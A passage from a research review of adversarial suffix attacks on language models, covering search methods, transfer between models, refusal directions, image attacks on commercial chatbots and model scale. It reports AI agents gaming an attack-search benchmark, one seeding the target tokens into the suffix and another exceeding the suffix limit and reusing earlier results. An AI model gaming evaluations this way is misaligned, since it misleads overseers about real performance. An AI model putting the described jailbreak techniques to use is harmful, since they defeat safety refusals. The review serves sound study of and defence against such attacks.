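The simplest gradient-free method, random search, replaces a few neighbouring tokens at random, tests a batch of such changes and keeps the best. Genetic search can evolve suffixes in the same way that it evolves altered sentences. BEAST builds a suffix from left to right, using tokens to which the target model assigns a high probability, and keeps the 15 most promising partial suffixes at each step. Most of these methods still need output probabilities to calculate the loss, so they don't work on a service that returns only text.

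RAL keeps most of the structure of a GCG-style search but replaces the gradient with random numbers, so its shortlist of swaps is random. RAL still uses the exact loss to choose which swap to keep, so even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a poor shortlist slows the search without leading it in the wrong direction.

The same reasoning explains why a rough estimate of the gradient can be good enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula to predict the gradient from numbers the model computes in an ordinary forward pass, which avoids the backward pass. On one set of requests to Qwen2.5-3B, GCG succeeded on 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact gradients. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were 19.4% and 17.2%. Where the attacks succeeded at all, predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes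 per second as exact gradients.

The formula works only for the model, objective and kind of prompt it was trained on. In one of Ciosek and colleagues' tests on embeddings, an attacker would have had to attack between 1,280 and 2,113 inputs to save as much time as training took.

### Why published success rates don't line up

Ciosek and colleagues' 17.2% for ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B is far below the 56% in Zou and colleagues' original tests and the 40% that Eddoubi and colleagues found. GBDA's results vary even more. It never exceeded 11% in Zou and colleagues' tests on Vicuna and Llama-2, but reached 40% on Vicuna after Geisler and colleagues tried more than a hundred settings. The requests, budgets, judges and settings all differed, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a newer search beats an older one.

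The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of search method. Akar also ran GCG on the German task with the usual kind of target, an opening that translates as "Here is my answer in German". This succeeded on 36.7% of prompts to Gemma-2-2B, compared with 86.7% when the same search was used to match the activations at strength 2.0.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found similar effects on requests that models refuse. They kept the search fixed and changed one other part of the attack at a time. Using a different target opening raised the median score on new requests by more than half. The biggest improvement came from placing a hand-written prompt around the request, and most of that gain came from the prompt's wording rather than the search.

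Running time isn't a fair measure either, because it depends on how the method is programmed. Ben-Tov and Sharif's implementation of GCG took about 60 minutes for 500 rounds, while a popular existing implementation took 149 minutes and ended with about the same loss.

Tests at equal compute avoid this by counting arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per model parameter for every token, and a backward pass takes about four. Each method gets the same total number of operations, which it can divide into many small rounds or a few large ones.

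This still leaves out the work of choosing a method's settings. That took about 31 hours on 24 GPUs in *SPARTA* (2025), which adapted GBDA to attack a system combining text and images.

### Fourteen methods on the same budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif's software library, TROPT, provides many of these methods through one interface. In June 2026 they used it to compare 14 of them on four open models with between 8 and 26 billion parameters. Every method used the same loss, a 20-token suffix and at most 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly the number needed for one run of the original GCG.

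For each model, they ran 15 requests with three random starting points. They ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached in a run, then averaged the ranks. The table gives four of the results.

| Method | Source of the shortlist | Candidates tested per round | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged over recent rounds | 256 | about 3.5 |
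| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random | 32 | about 5 |

HotFlip came last, which makes sense because the version tested accepts the gradient's top-ranked swap without checking the actual loss. GBDA, PEZ (another relaxation) and the methods that build a suffix from left to right also did poorly.

Two methods had to differ by 1.48 ranks for the difference to be statistically significant. PAL was significantly better than GCG, but MAC wasn't. RAL performed about as well as GCG without using a gradient.

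The third column shows one possible reason for these results. A GCG round takes about as much compute as 515 forward passes and a RAL round about 32, so RAL can run 16 rounds in the compute GCG uses for one. PAL and MAC also use smaller rounds than GCG. Some of the advantage of these methods may therefore come from a better batch size rather than the search algorithm, and Ben-Tov and Sharif take the results as evidence that the methods are sensitive to tuning.

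The order was nearly the same on a different task, in which the attacker adds 30 tokens to a passage so that a search system returns it for many queries. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and PAL, MAC and GCG led again. The correlation with a judge's scores for the models' actual replies was 0.90, so a search that reached a lower loss usually produced more successful attacks.

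Cutting the compute budget to a thirtieth changed the ranking more, lowering its correlation with the full-budget ranking to 0.58. BEAST and a similar method did relatively better at the smaller budget because they improve quickly and stop before using a tenth of the full one. The full-budget ranking therefore doesn't compare them with the other methods at equal compute.

Mean ranks also don't show the size of a difference, since a narrow loss counts the same as a large one. The only relaxations in the test were PEZ and GBDA, which Guo and colleagues had designed for classifiers. The test did not include PGD or ADC, a 2024 relaxation that gradually concentrates each mixture on fewer tokens.

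### Letting AI agents write the search

*Claudini*, by Panfilov and colleagues, included both PGD and ADC in its comparison. The comparison began in March 2026 as an experiment to test whether AI agents could invent better attacks. An agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, had the code and results of all 33 earlier methods. It repeatedly wrote a new search program, ran it on a fixed budget and studied the result, without human intervention.

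In the main task, which was harmless, each method searched for 15 input tokens that would make a model output ten particular tokens. The researchers drew these target tokens at random from the model's vocabulary so that they had no meaning to exploit, and the task tested only how well the method searched.

The researchers compared the agent with Optuna, a program that tries different settings for an existing method and learns from the results. Optuna made 100 attempts for each of 25 earlier methods. The agent wrote about 100 versions in total, and its sixth beat Optuna's best result on the training targets.

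Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss on new targets over five models from 4.43 to 3.26, almost the same as the best untuned method (3.23). A researcher could therefore match several years of published improvements just by tuning the original method. Without tuning, PGD averaged 4.44 and ADC 4.47, about the same as GCG. PGD's speed advantage in Geisler and colleagues' test therefore didn't carry over to this one, although Panfilov and colleagues had removed the extra weight that PGD normally gives to the first target token.

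The agent's version 82 shared the lowest average, 1.85, with another of its versions. The best tuned earlier method averaged 2.51. Results for single models were more mixed:

| Model | Best earlier method, untuned | Best earlier method, tuned | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
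| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The agent hadn't used the last two models while developing its methods. Version 82 won clearly on Qwen and Llama-3 and narrowly on Gemma-7B, but lost on the other two. The comparison slightly disadvantages Version 82, because the earlier columns show the best result from many methods, chosen separately for each model. Even so, no single method was best on every model.

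Version 82 mostly combines known techniques. It joins two variants of ADC with a way of rescaling gradients from a different attack, and the agent then spent dozens of versions adjusting the settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, such as replacing some tokens at random.

Both agents did much better when they started with the full library of earlier methods than with GCG alone. On the training targets for Qwen, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only GCG, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents could still use the internet in the GCG-only runs, and Opus found one of the missing methods online.

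The results matter even though the parts were old. GCG was a small change to AutoPrompt, and Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's settings with MAC's averaging into a method that ranked slightly above both, though within the margin of error. The agent beat Optuna, which could only adjust one method at a time, and this shows how much researchers still had to gain by combining methods. The experiment is weaker evidence that agents can invent a new kind of search, but Panfilov and colleagues point out that their set-up made the agent run a complete attack for every idea, which may have discouraged bolder attempts.

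Version 82 also shows that relaxation can work better than it did in GBDA and PEZ. A search that starts from mixtures of tokens can beat one that swaps real tokens, if it rounds the mixtures well. The agents' methods succeeded more often than earlier ones against open models that developers had trained to detect or resist attacks.

Some agents lowered the loss without finding a better search method. GPT-5.5 started its search with the ten target tokens already in the suffix, which had room for 15. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any other agent's, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. In another run, once Claude stopped producing new ideas, it began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, try many random starting points and reuse the best suffix from earlier runs. The training loss fell sharply, but the gains disappeared on requests that the agent hadn't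 seen.

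## Why does an attack found on one model work on another?

An attack can transfer across prompts or across models. It transfers across prompts if it works on inputs the search didn't use, as a universal trigger does on new film reviews. It transfers across models if it works on a network the search didn't use. Zou and colleagues built GCG suffixes on open models and tried them on GPT-3.5 with new requests, so those suffixes had to transfer in both ways.

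Transfer across models is more puzzling than transfer across prompts, which only requires one model to process many inputs in a similar way. There is no obvious reason why two networks that start from different random weights should make the same mistakes. Most theories about this come from research on images.

### Attack directions that networks share

If only one precise change fooled a network, that change would be unlikely to fool a second network. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) therefore looked for attack directions at right angles to one another, to count how many independent changes fool a network.

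A small step along the gradient raises the loss as fast as possible. A step of the same length in another direction achieves a fraction α of that rise, where α is the cosine of the angle between the two. For any set of directions at right angles, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1. If a fraction α of the full rise is enough to cause an error, the number of such directions is therefore

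k = 1/α², rounded down,

as long as the input has at least that many numbers. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, there are 25 directions.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this on MNIST digits, with steps of length up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. For each pair of networks, they built the attacks on one and tried them on the other.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
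| Directions that fool the first network | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Directions that also fool the second | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Random mixtures that fool the first | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

The networks share so many directions because their decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, lie close together. In the attack direction, a digit was on average 1.64 from the first network's boundary, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. Adversarially training the second network widened the gap to 0.63, but a step of length 5 still went well past both boundaries.

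Some attacks can be computed without using any network. A classifier that tells 3s from 7s has to respond to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Tramèr and colleagues moved each digit a fixed distance along that difference, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

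They also built a case where transfer fails. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A quadratic model can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't use this pattern. Each model was still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred before the change. This suggests that two fragile models share errors only if they also rely on similar patterns.

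### Similar gradients and simpler models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked what determines how much damage a transferred attack does. The attacker has a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real target, and takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that step, then

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × G × cos θ,

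where G is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If G is 2 and ε is 0.1, an attacker with the target's own gradient can raise the loss by 0.2. With a surrogate whose gradient points 60 degrees away, the rise is 0.1.

Demontis and colleagues identified three factors, two of which appear in the formula. A target with large gradients is easy to fool with any attack, including a transferred one, and a surrogate works better if its gradient points the same way as the target's. The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the surrogate were trained on different data. A complex surrogate can have a bumpy loss, and the search may settle in a dip that exists only in that model, so simpler surrogates usually produce attacks that transfer better. Tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers from logistic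 regression to deep networks, supported all three factors.

This also explains why stronger attacks tend to transfer better. An input that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's, and pushing it further leaves some margin for the difference between the two. Szegedy and colleagues also found that their attacks transferred better when they enlarged the changes.

Most of this evidence is correlational, but in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) trained the surrogate further so that its predictions agreed more closely with those of a second, independently trained network. Attacks built on the retrained surrogate transferred significantly better to a range of image classifiers. Making one model imitate another's outputs can therefore increase transfer, which is relevant to chatbots trained on other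 chatbots' outputs.

### Learning from mislabelled photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why separately trained networks end up with similar gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that the networks learn the same patterns from their data, and that these patterns help predict the correct label but are easily disrupted by small input changes.

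Here, a feature is any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

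The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, choose a new class and change the pixels slightly until the network predicts it.
3. Give the photograph the new class as its label. A picture that is plainly of a dog may now have the label "cat".
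4. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. If the changes were meaningless noise, it would have learned nothing that helped it recognise real cats. The last column gives results for a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

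| Labels used in training | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its scores are the lowest. In that experiment, every dog might be relabelled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a network that relied on visible content would fit the training labels perfectly and then call real dogs cats in the test. The network still got 43.7% right, so it had learned a good deal from the changes that people can't see. With random labels, the accuracy could instead come from faint visible traces of the new class that the changes add, but Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that such traces account for a small part of it.

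To test whether shared features explain transfer, researchers trained five network designs on photographs altered to fool a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs. Five designs is a small sample, but this pattern is what we would expect if the networks relied on the same features.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that don't transfer, and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. A search on a single model can find features that other models share, bugs specific to that model, or both, which may be why transfer rates vary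 so much.

In the SNLI dataset, the word "nobody" is a useful but fragile feature that people can read, which would explain why Wallace and colleagues' trigger transferred to a model left out of the search. The fluent triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* also transferred. They were built on an older recurrent network and cut a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. They also cut the accuracy of a network trained on a different set of film reviews by 18% to 34%.

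### Do suffixes really transfer between chatbots?

After Zou and colleagues' success with commercial models, many researchers assumed that a suffix found on one chatbot would usually work on others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They used GCG to build three suffixes for each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that had worked before, then measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies.

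The suffixes worked on some of the other models, such as MPT-7B, but had almost no effect on the six whose developers had used preference training for safety: two versions each of Llama-2, Gemma and Starling. Suffixes built on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 didn't work on the other.

That last result is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because GCG often failed on the model it was attacking. Three suffixes built directly on the larger Llama-2 raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points. The suffixes built on Vicuna are better evidence, since Vicuna is easy to attack.

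Meade and colleagues consider transfer dependable only if most runs of the search produce a good suffix and that suffix works on most other models. GCG met neither condition in their tests, though they don't deny that some suffixes transfer.

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the published version of the study, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found equally inconsistent transfer with two other attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN. They also repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment under the original conditions and got similar results for Guanaco, MPT and Vicuna. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 as well, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The two groups disagree less about the measurements than about how far to generalise from them. Zou and colleagues happened to test several models that were easy to attack, and Meade and colleagues added six that were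 not easy to attack.

Related training data may explain more of the difference. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users shared from ChatGPT, so it learned to imitate one of the targets. Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests that this kind of imitation should help attacks transfer. GPT-3.5 was also the commercial model that Zou and colleagues' suffixes fooled most often. But the suffixes also worked fairly often on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, so a link to ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation.

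A model trained to imitate another's replies can learn to refuse harmful requests without gaining the other model's resistance to attack. When Meade and colleagues trained a base model on Llama-2's chat replies, it learned to refuse almost every harmful request, but a GCG suffix still overcame it quickly. They first attributed this difference in resistance to preference training. For the published version of their paper, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without preference optimisation, and both versions were about equally easy to attack. Scale, data or the developers' own attack testing may therefore matter as much as the training method.

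The study also shows that transfer to new requests and transfer to other models need to be measured separately. Suffixes built on 25 requests to an easily attacked model generally worked on new requests to that model, even on quite different subjects, but could be useless on another model.

### A direction for refusal

One explanation for transfer across prompts is that a model refuses many different requests through the same internal mechanism. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on 128 harmless requests from those on 128 harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Akar later used a similar method with English and German texts. Arditi, Obeso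 and colleagues computed a direction at each layer for each token that the chat program adds after the user's message, and kept the one that had the most effect on refusals with the fewest side effects.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and the refusal direction r is (1, 0). A request with the activation (4, 1) has a component of 4 along that direction. To erase this component, the researchers compute

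x′ = x − (r · x) r,

which here gives (0, 1). They did this for every token at every layer. In all 13 chat models they tested, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for example, would no longer list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

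These are interventions, so they show that the direction affects refusal rather than just correlating with it. But refusal probably depends on more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), later researchers found families of directions that control refusal. Others found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a successful attack can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

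The refusal direction may also explain how a suffix works. The chat program adds the same tokens to every request, so those tokens can reflect the request's content only through attention, the part of each layer that combines information from earlier tokens. Arditi and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that adversarial suffixes stop the refusal direction from spreading across token positions. Since a suffix sits between the request and the reply, it may do this by drawing attention away from the request. If so, the suffix wouldn't need to match the request's subject, and the same one could work on many requests.

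### 990,000 tests per model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG from 100 random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't built for, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

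They measured three things for each combination. Refusal connectivity is the component of the original request's activation along the refusal direction. Suffix push is how far the suffix reduces that component. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions combined. In the two-number example, if a suffix changes the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 5), the refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

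The table shows how strongly each property predicted success. A coefficient of b means an increase of one standard deviation in that property multiplies the odds of success by e^b. "Together" means the calculation included all three activation measures and their interactions. Prompt similarity is how similar the model's activations are for the new request and the request the suffix was built for.

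| Property | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt similarity, alone | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |

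Suffix push is the most consistent predictor of success. If a suffix has a 1% chance of success, one extra standard deviation of push raises it to about 3% on Llama-3.2 and 27% on Llama-2. Requests with a strong refusal component were harder to attack, and on Vicuna this mattered more than push. On Llama-3.2, the effect of the refusal component was too small to distinguish from chance.

Orthogonal shift helps on every model when considered alone, but once the calculation includes the other measures, its effect is positive on some models and negative on others. Suffixes that move the activations a long way probably also tend to push against refusal, so that push may account for much of the orthogonal shift's apparent benefit.

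Similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was built for and succeed on others. This fits the idea that suffixes weaken a general refusal mechanism.

Suffixes built on Llama-3.2, which Ball and colleagues describe as the better aligned model, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama-3.2. A suffix may need a stronger push to overcome a resistant model, which could help it transfer, but Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes. Results from one pair of models aren't enough to tell which explanation matters more. Suffix push again predicted success from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to find any reliable predictor.

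### From prediction to intervention

A strong correlation between suffix push and success doesn't show that the push causes success. Ball and colleagues measured the activations after the model had processed the suffix, just before it started to reply. By then the activations may already reflect whether the model will refuse, so the measured push could partly indicate the outcome rather than cause it.

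They therefore tried two interventions. In one, they had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and found that versions with a smaller refusal component were only slightly easier to attack. The correlation was −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2, which accounts for about 1% and 3% of the variation. Rephrasing also changes other things about a request, so even this small effect may have another cause.

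In the other, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suffix push. With the best of six weights for this term, the success rate on Llama-3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 tests. Rewarding orthogonal shift instead raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 tests. In both cases, very large weights made the attacks worse.

These results support a causal role better than the correlations do, but they are modest. Picking the best of six weights makes the gain look larger than it would in a fresh test. The researchers also tested the suffixes on the same 20 requests they built them for, so one test in 20 paired a suffix with its own request, and the totals mix direct success with transfer. The case for refusal as a cause rests more on Arditi and colleagues' experiments, which changed the direction itself.

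### Changing the input or the representation

Some attacks hardly transfer. In two studies from 2024, images optimised to make one vision-language model comply with harmful requests failed on other such models. To explain such failures, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025) that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations don't unless the models represent things similarly.

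They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w. The second stores the same information in rotated form and has weights that undo the rotation. Any change to x has exactly the same effect on both. But if an attacker adds a change δ to the representation instead,

effect on the first network = w · δ,
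effect on the second network = w · Qδ,

where Q is the rotation. With w = (1, 0) and δ = (−1, 0), the attack lowers the first network's output by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, −1) and the second network's output doesn't change at all. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the effect is typically 1/√H of the original. With 4,096 dimensions, that is under 2%.

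Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also experimented with ten trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were designed to fool, while changes to an inner layer usually did much worse on new classifiers.

Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with 80 soft tokens, which are embeddings that can take any value, like those Akar used to make a model answer in German. These attacks almost never worked on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in their later training. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two of those versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. However, the soft-token attacks were unstable even on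 the models they were built for, and Gupta and colleagues relied on Zou and colleagues' earlier results to compare them with real tokens.

Researchers ran GCG on 16 vision-language models without images. A suffix built on two of the models could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time on the other 14, and seemed to work better on models that used the same underlying language model. An attack on the input can therefore transfer but doesn't always, which is consistent with Meade and colleagues' results.

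### Images that fool production models

In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues reported image attacks that did work on commercial vision-language models, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They built the attacks using public CLIP models, which convert images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the text describes the image. The attack uses ordinary projected gradient descent to change a photograph until several CLIP models give it numbers close to those of a different image or phrase. It usually changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps.

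In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-known historical events, including the Moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked six models five times whether each event was real. In a second test, they altered photographs of ten public figures to look like one another to the models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people, so the researchers left them out of that test.

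| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

The Gemini row combines results from Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the events and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people. Eight photographs are a small sample, but attacks also transferred substantially in the identity test, which used 90 altered images.

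Zhang and colleagues' images worked on systems whose designs the researchers didn't know. These results rule out a simple version of Gupta and colleagues' theory, in which images count as attacks on a representation and so don't transfer. Gupta and colleagues had suggested that an image affects the language model much as an internal change would, because an adapter, a small network trained separately for each system, translates the image into numbers the language model can use.

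The attack's goal may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model misidentify an image and then answer normally. Many image encoders learn similar visual patterns from similar data, so a change that makes a face resemble someone else's to several CLIP models may well have the same effect on other encoders. An image meant to make a model break its rules depends on how a particular adapter and language model respond to unusual numbers, and other systems may respond differently. Zhang and colleagues note the same split in earlier work, where misrecognition attacks transferred consistently but image attacks on a model's rules didn't.

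On this account, whether an attack transfers depends on whether the target responds to a change in the same way as the surrogate. Whether the change is made through the input is only a rough guide to that. Zhang and colleagues also found that pictures with prominent text were harder to use, probably because the models could read the words. For a photograph of a medicine box, they had to allow changes four times as large.

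## Are larger models harder to attack?

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP models to alter photographs so that they fooled commercial models. The commercial models are probably far larger than the CLIP models, so size was not enough to protect them. But large and small models seldom differ only in size. The larger model has often had more safety training, each round of an attack on it takes more compute, and it may reason at length before it answers. Any of these differences can change the attack success rate.

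### More parameters, same training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of how model size affects vulnerability to attack in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to almost 12 billion parameters, which have nearly the same design and training data at every size. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

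They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training each one on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging IMDB film reviews, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch), and saying which of two words is longer (WordLength). A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 still refused harmful requests under attack. The attacks were GCG, BEAST and random tokens, which all add a suffix to the text.

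On IMDB, larger models seemed much harder to attack. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20%. On Spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were just as uneven, as size helped somewhat on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

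Higher accuracy on unattacked text doesn't explain why larger models are harder to fool on some tasks but not others. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, that accuracy rose by about nine percentage points on IMDB and eight on WordLength, but only the IMDB classifier became harder to fool.

These attacks were weak. Howe and colleagues chose the number of rounds for each task so that the success rates wouldn't all be near 0% or 100%. GCG ran for ten rounds on IMDB and Spam and two on WordLength, compared with 500 in Zou and colleagues' experiments. The 20% on IMDB therefore shows that the largest model was harder to fool within ten rounds than the smallest, but a longer attack would have fooled it more often.

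Other tests also found that size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models, which score other models' answers, with one, three and eight billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and inserting a sentence worked more often as the models got larger. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), BAE's word swaps sometimes hurt the largest model in a family more than the smaller ones, on multiple-choice questions that they had all answered about equally well before the swaps.

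### Size with safety training

Size consistently helped Howe and colleagues' models on only one task, refusing harmful requests. The larger the Qwen2.5 chat model, the less often GCG overcame a refusal. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already received safety training from their developers, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models benefit more from it.

An earlier experiment with human attackers points the same way. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things in open conversation. They collected nearly 39,000 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, in four versions:

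| Version | Did larger models resist better? |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | No |
| Model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless | No |
| Prompted model that drafts 16 replies and shows the least harmful | No, but hardest to attack at every size |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback | Yes |

The version that filtered its own drafts often stayed harmless by being evasive. The version trained by reinforcement learning improved with size, but Ganguli and colleagues trained each model against a preference model of the same size, which scored its replies for harm. The largest model therefore had the largest scorer, and a better scorer may explain part of its advantage. Three sizes are also few for establishing a trend, and about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

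Comparisons across developers are harder to interpret. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, reported that GCG succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% to a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% to OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion. They attribute the fall to size, arguing that larger models have a more complicated loss that is harder to search. But the three models come from three companies with different safety training, and GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, so any of these differences could explain the results.

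When a comparison includes more models, attack success no longer falls consistently with size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with three billion parameters, but 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with seven billion. The rate was about 18% for each of two Llama models with eight billion. In this comparison, the company that trained a model mattered more than a doubling of its size.

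### Learning from attacked examples

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts with GCG, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They increased the attack from 8 GCG iterations to 64 as the model improved, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped producing errors the model could learn from.

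Adversarial training protected models far more reliably than adding parameters did. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness. The main reason seems to be that they started out more robust. Within each family, models of all sizes improved at about the same rate, so those that began with a lower attack success rate reached the target sooner. Howe and colleagues found no sign that large models widened their lead during training.

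Larger models needed fewer examples, but their adversarial training didn't take less compute. Training on a text and searching for an attack on it both require running the network, which takes compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a model with 100 times as many parameters needs only a fifth as many rounds, its adversarial training still takes 20 times as much compute.

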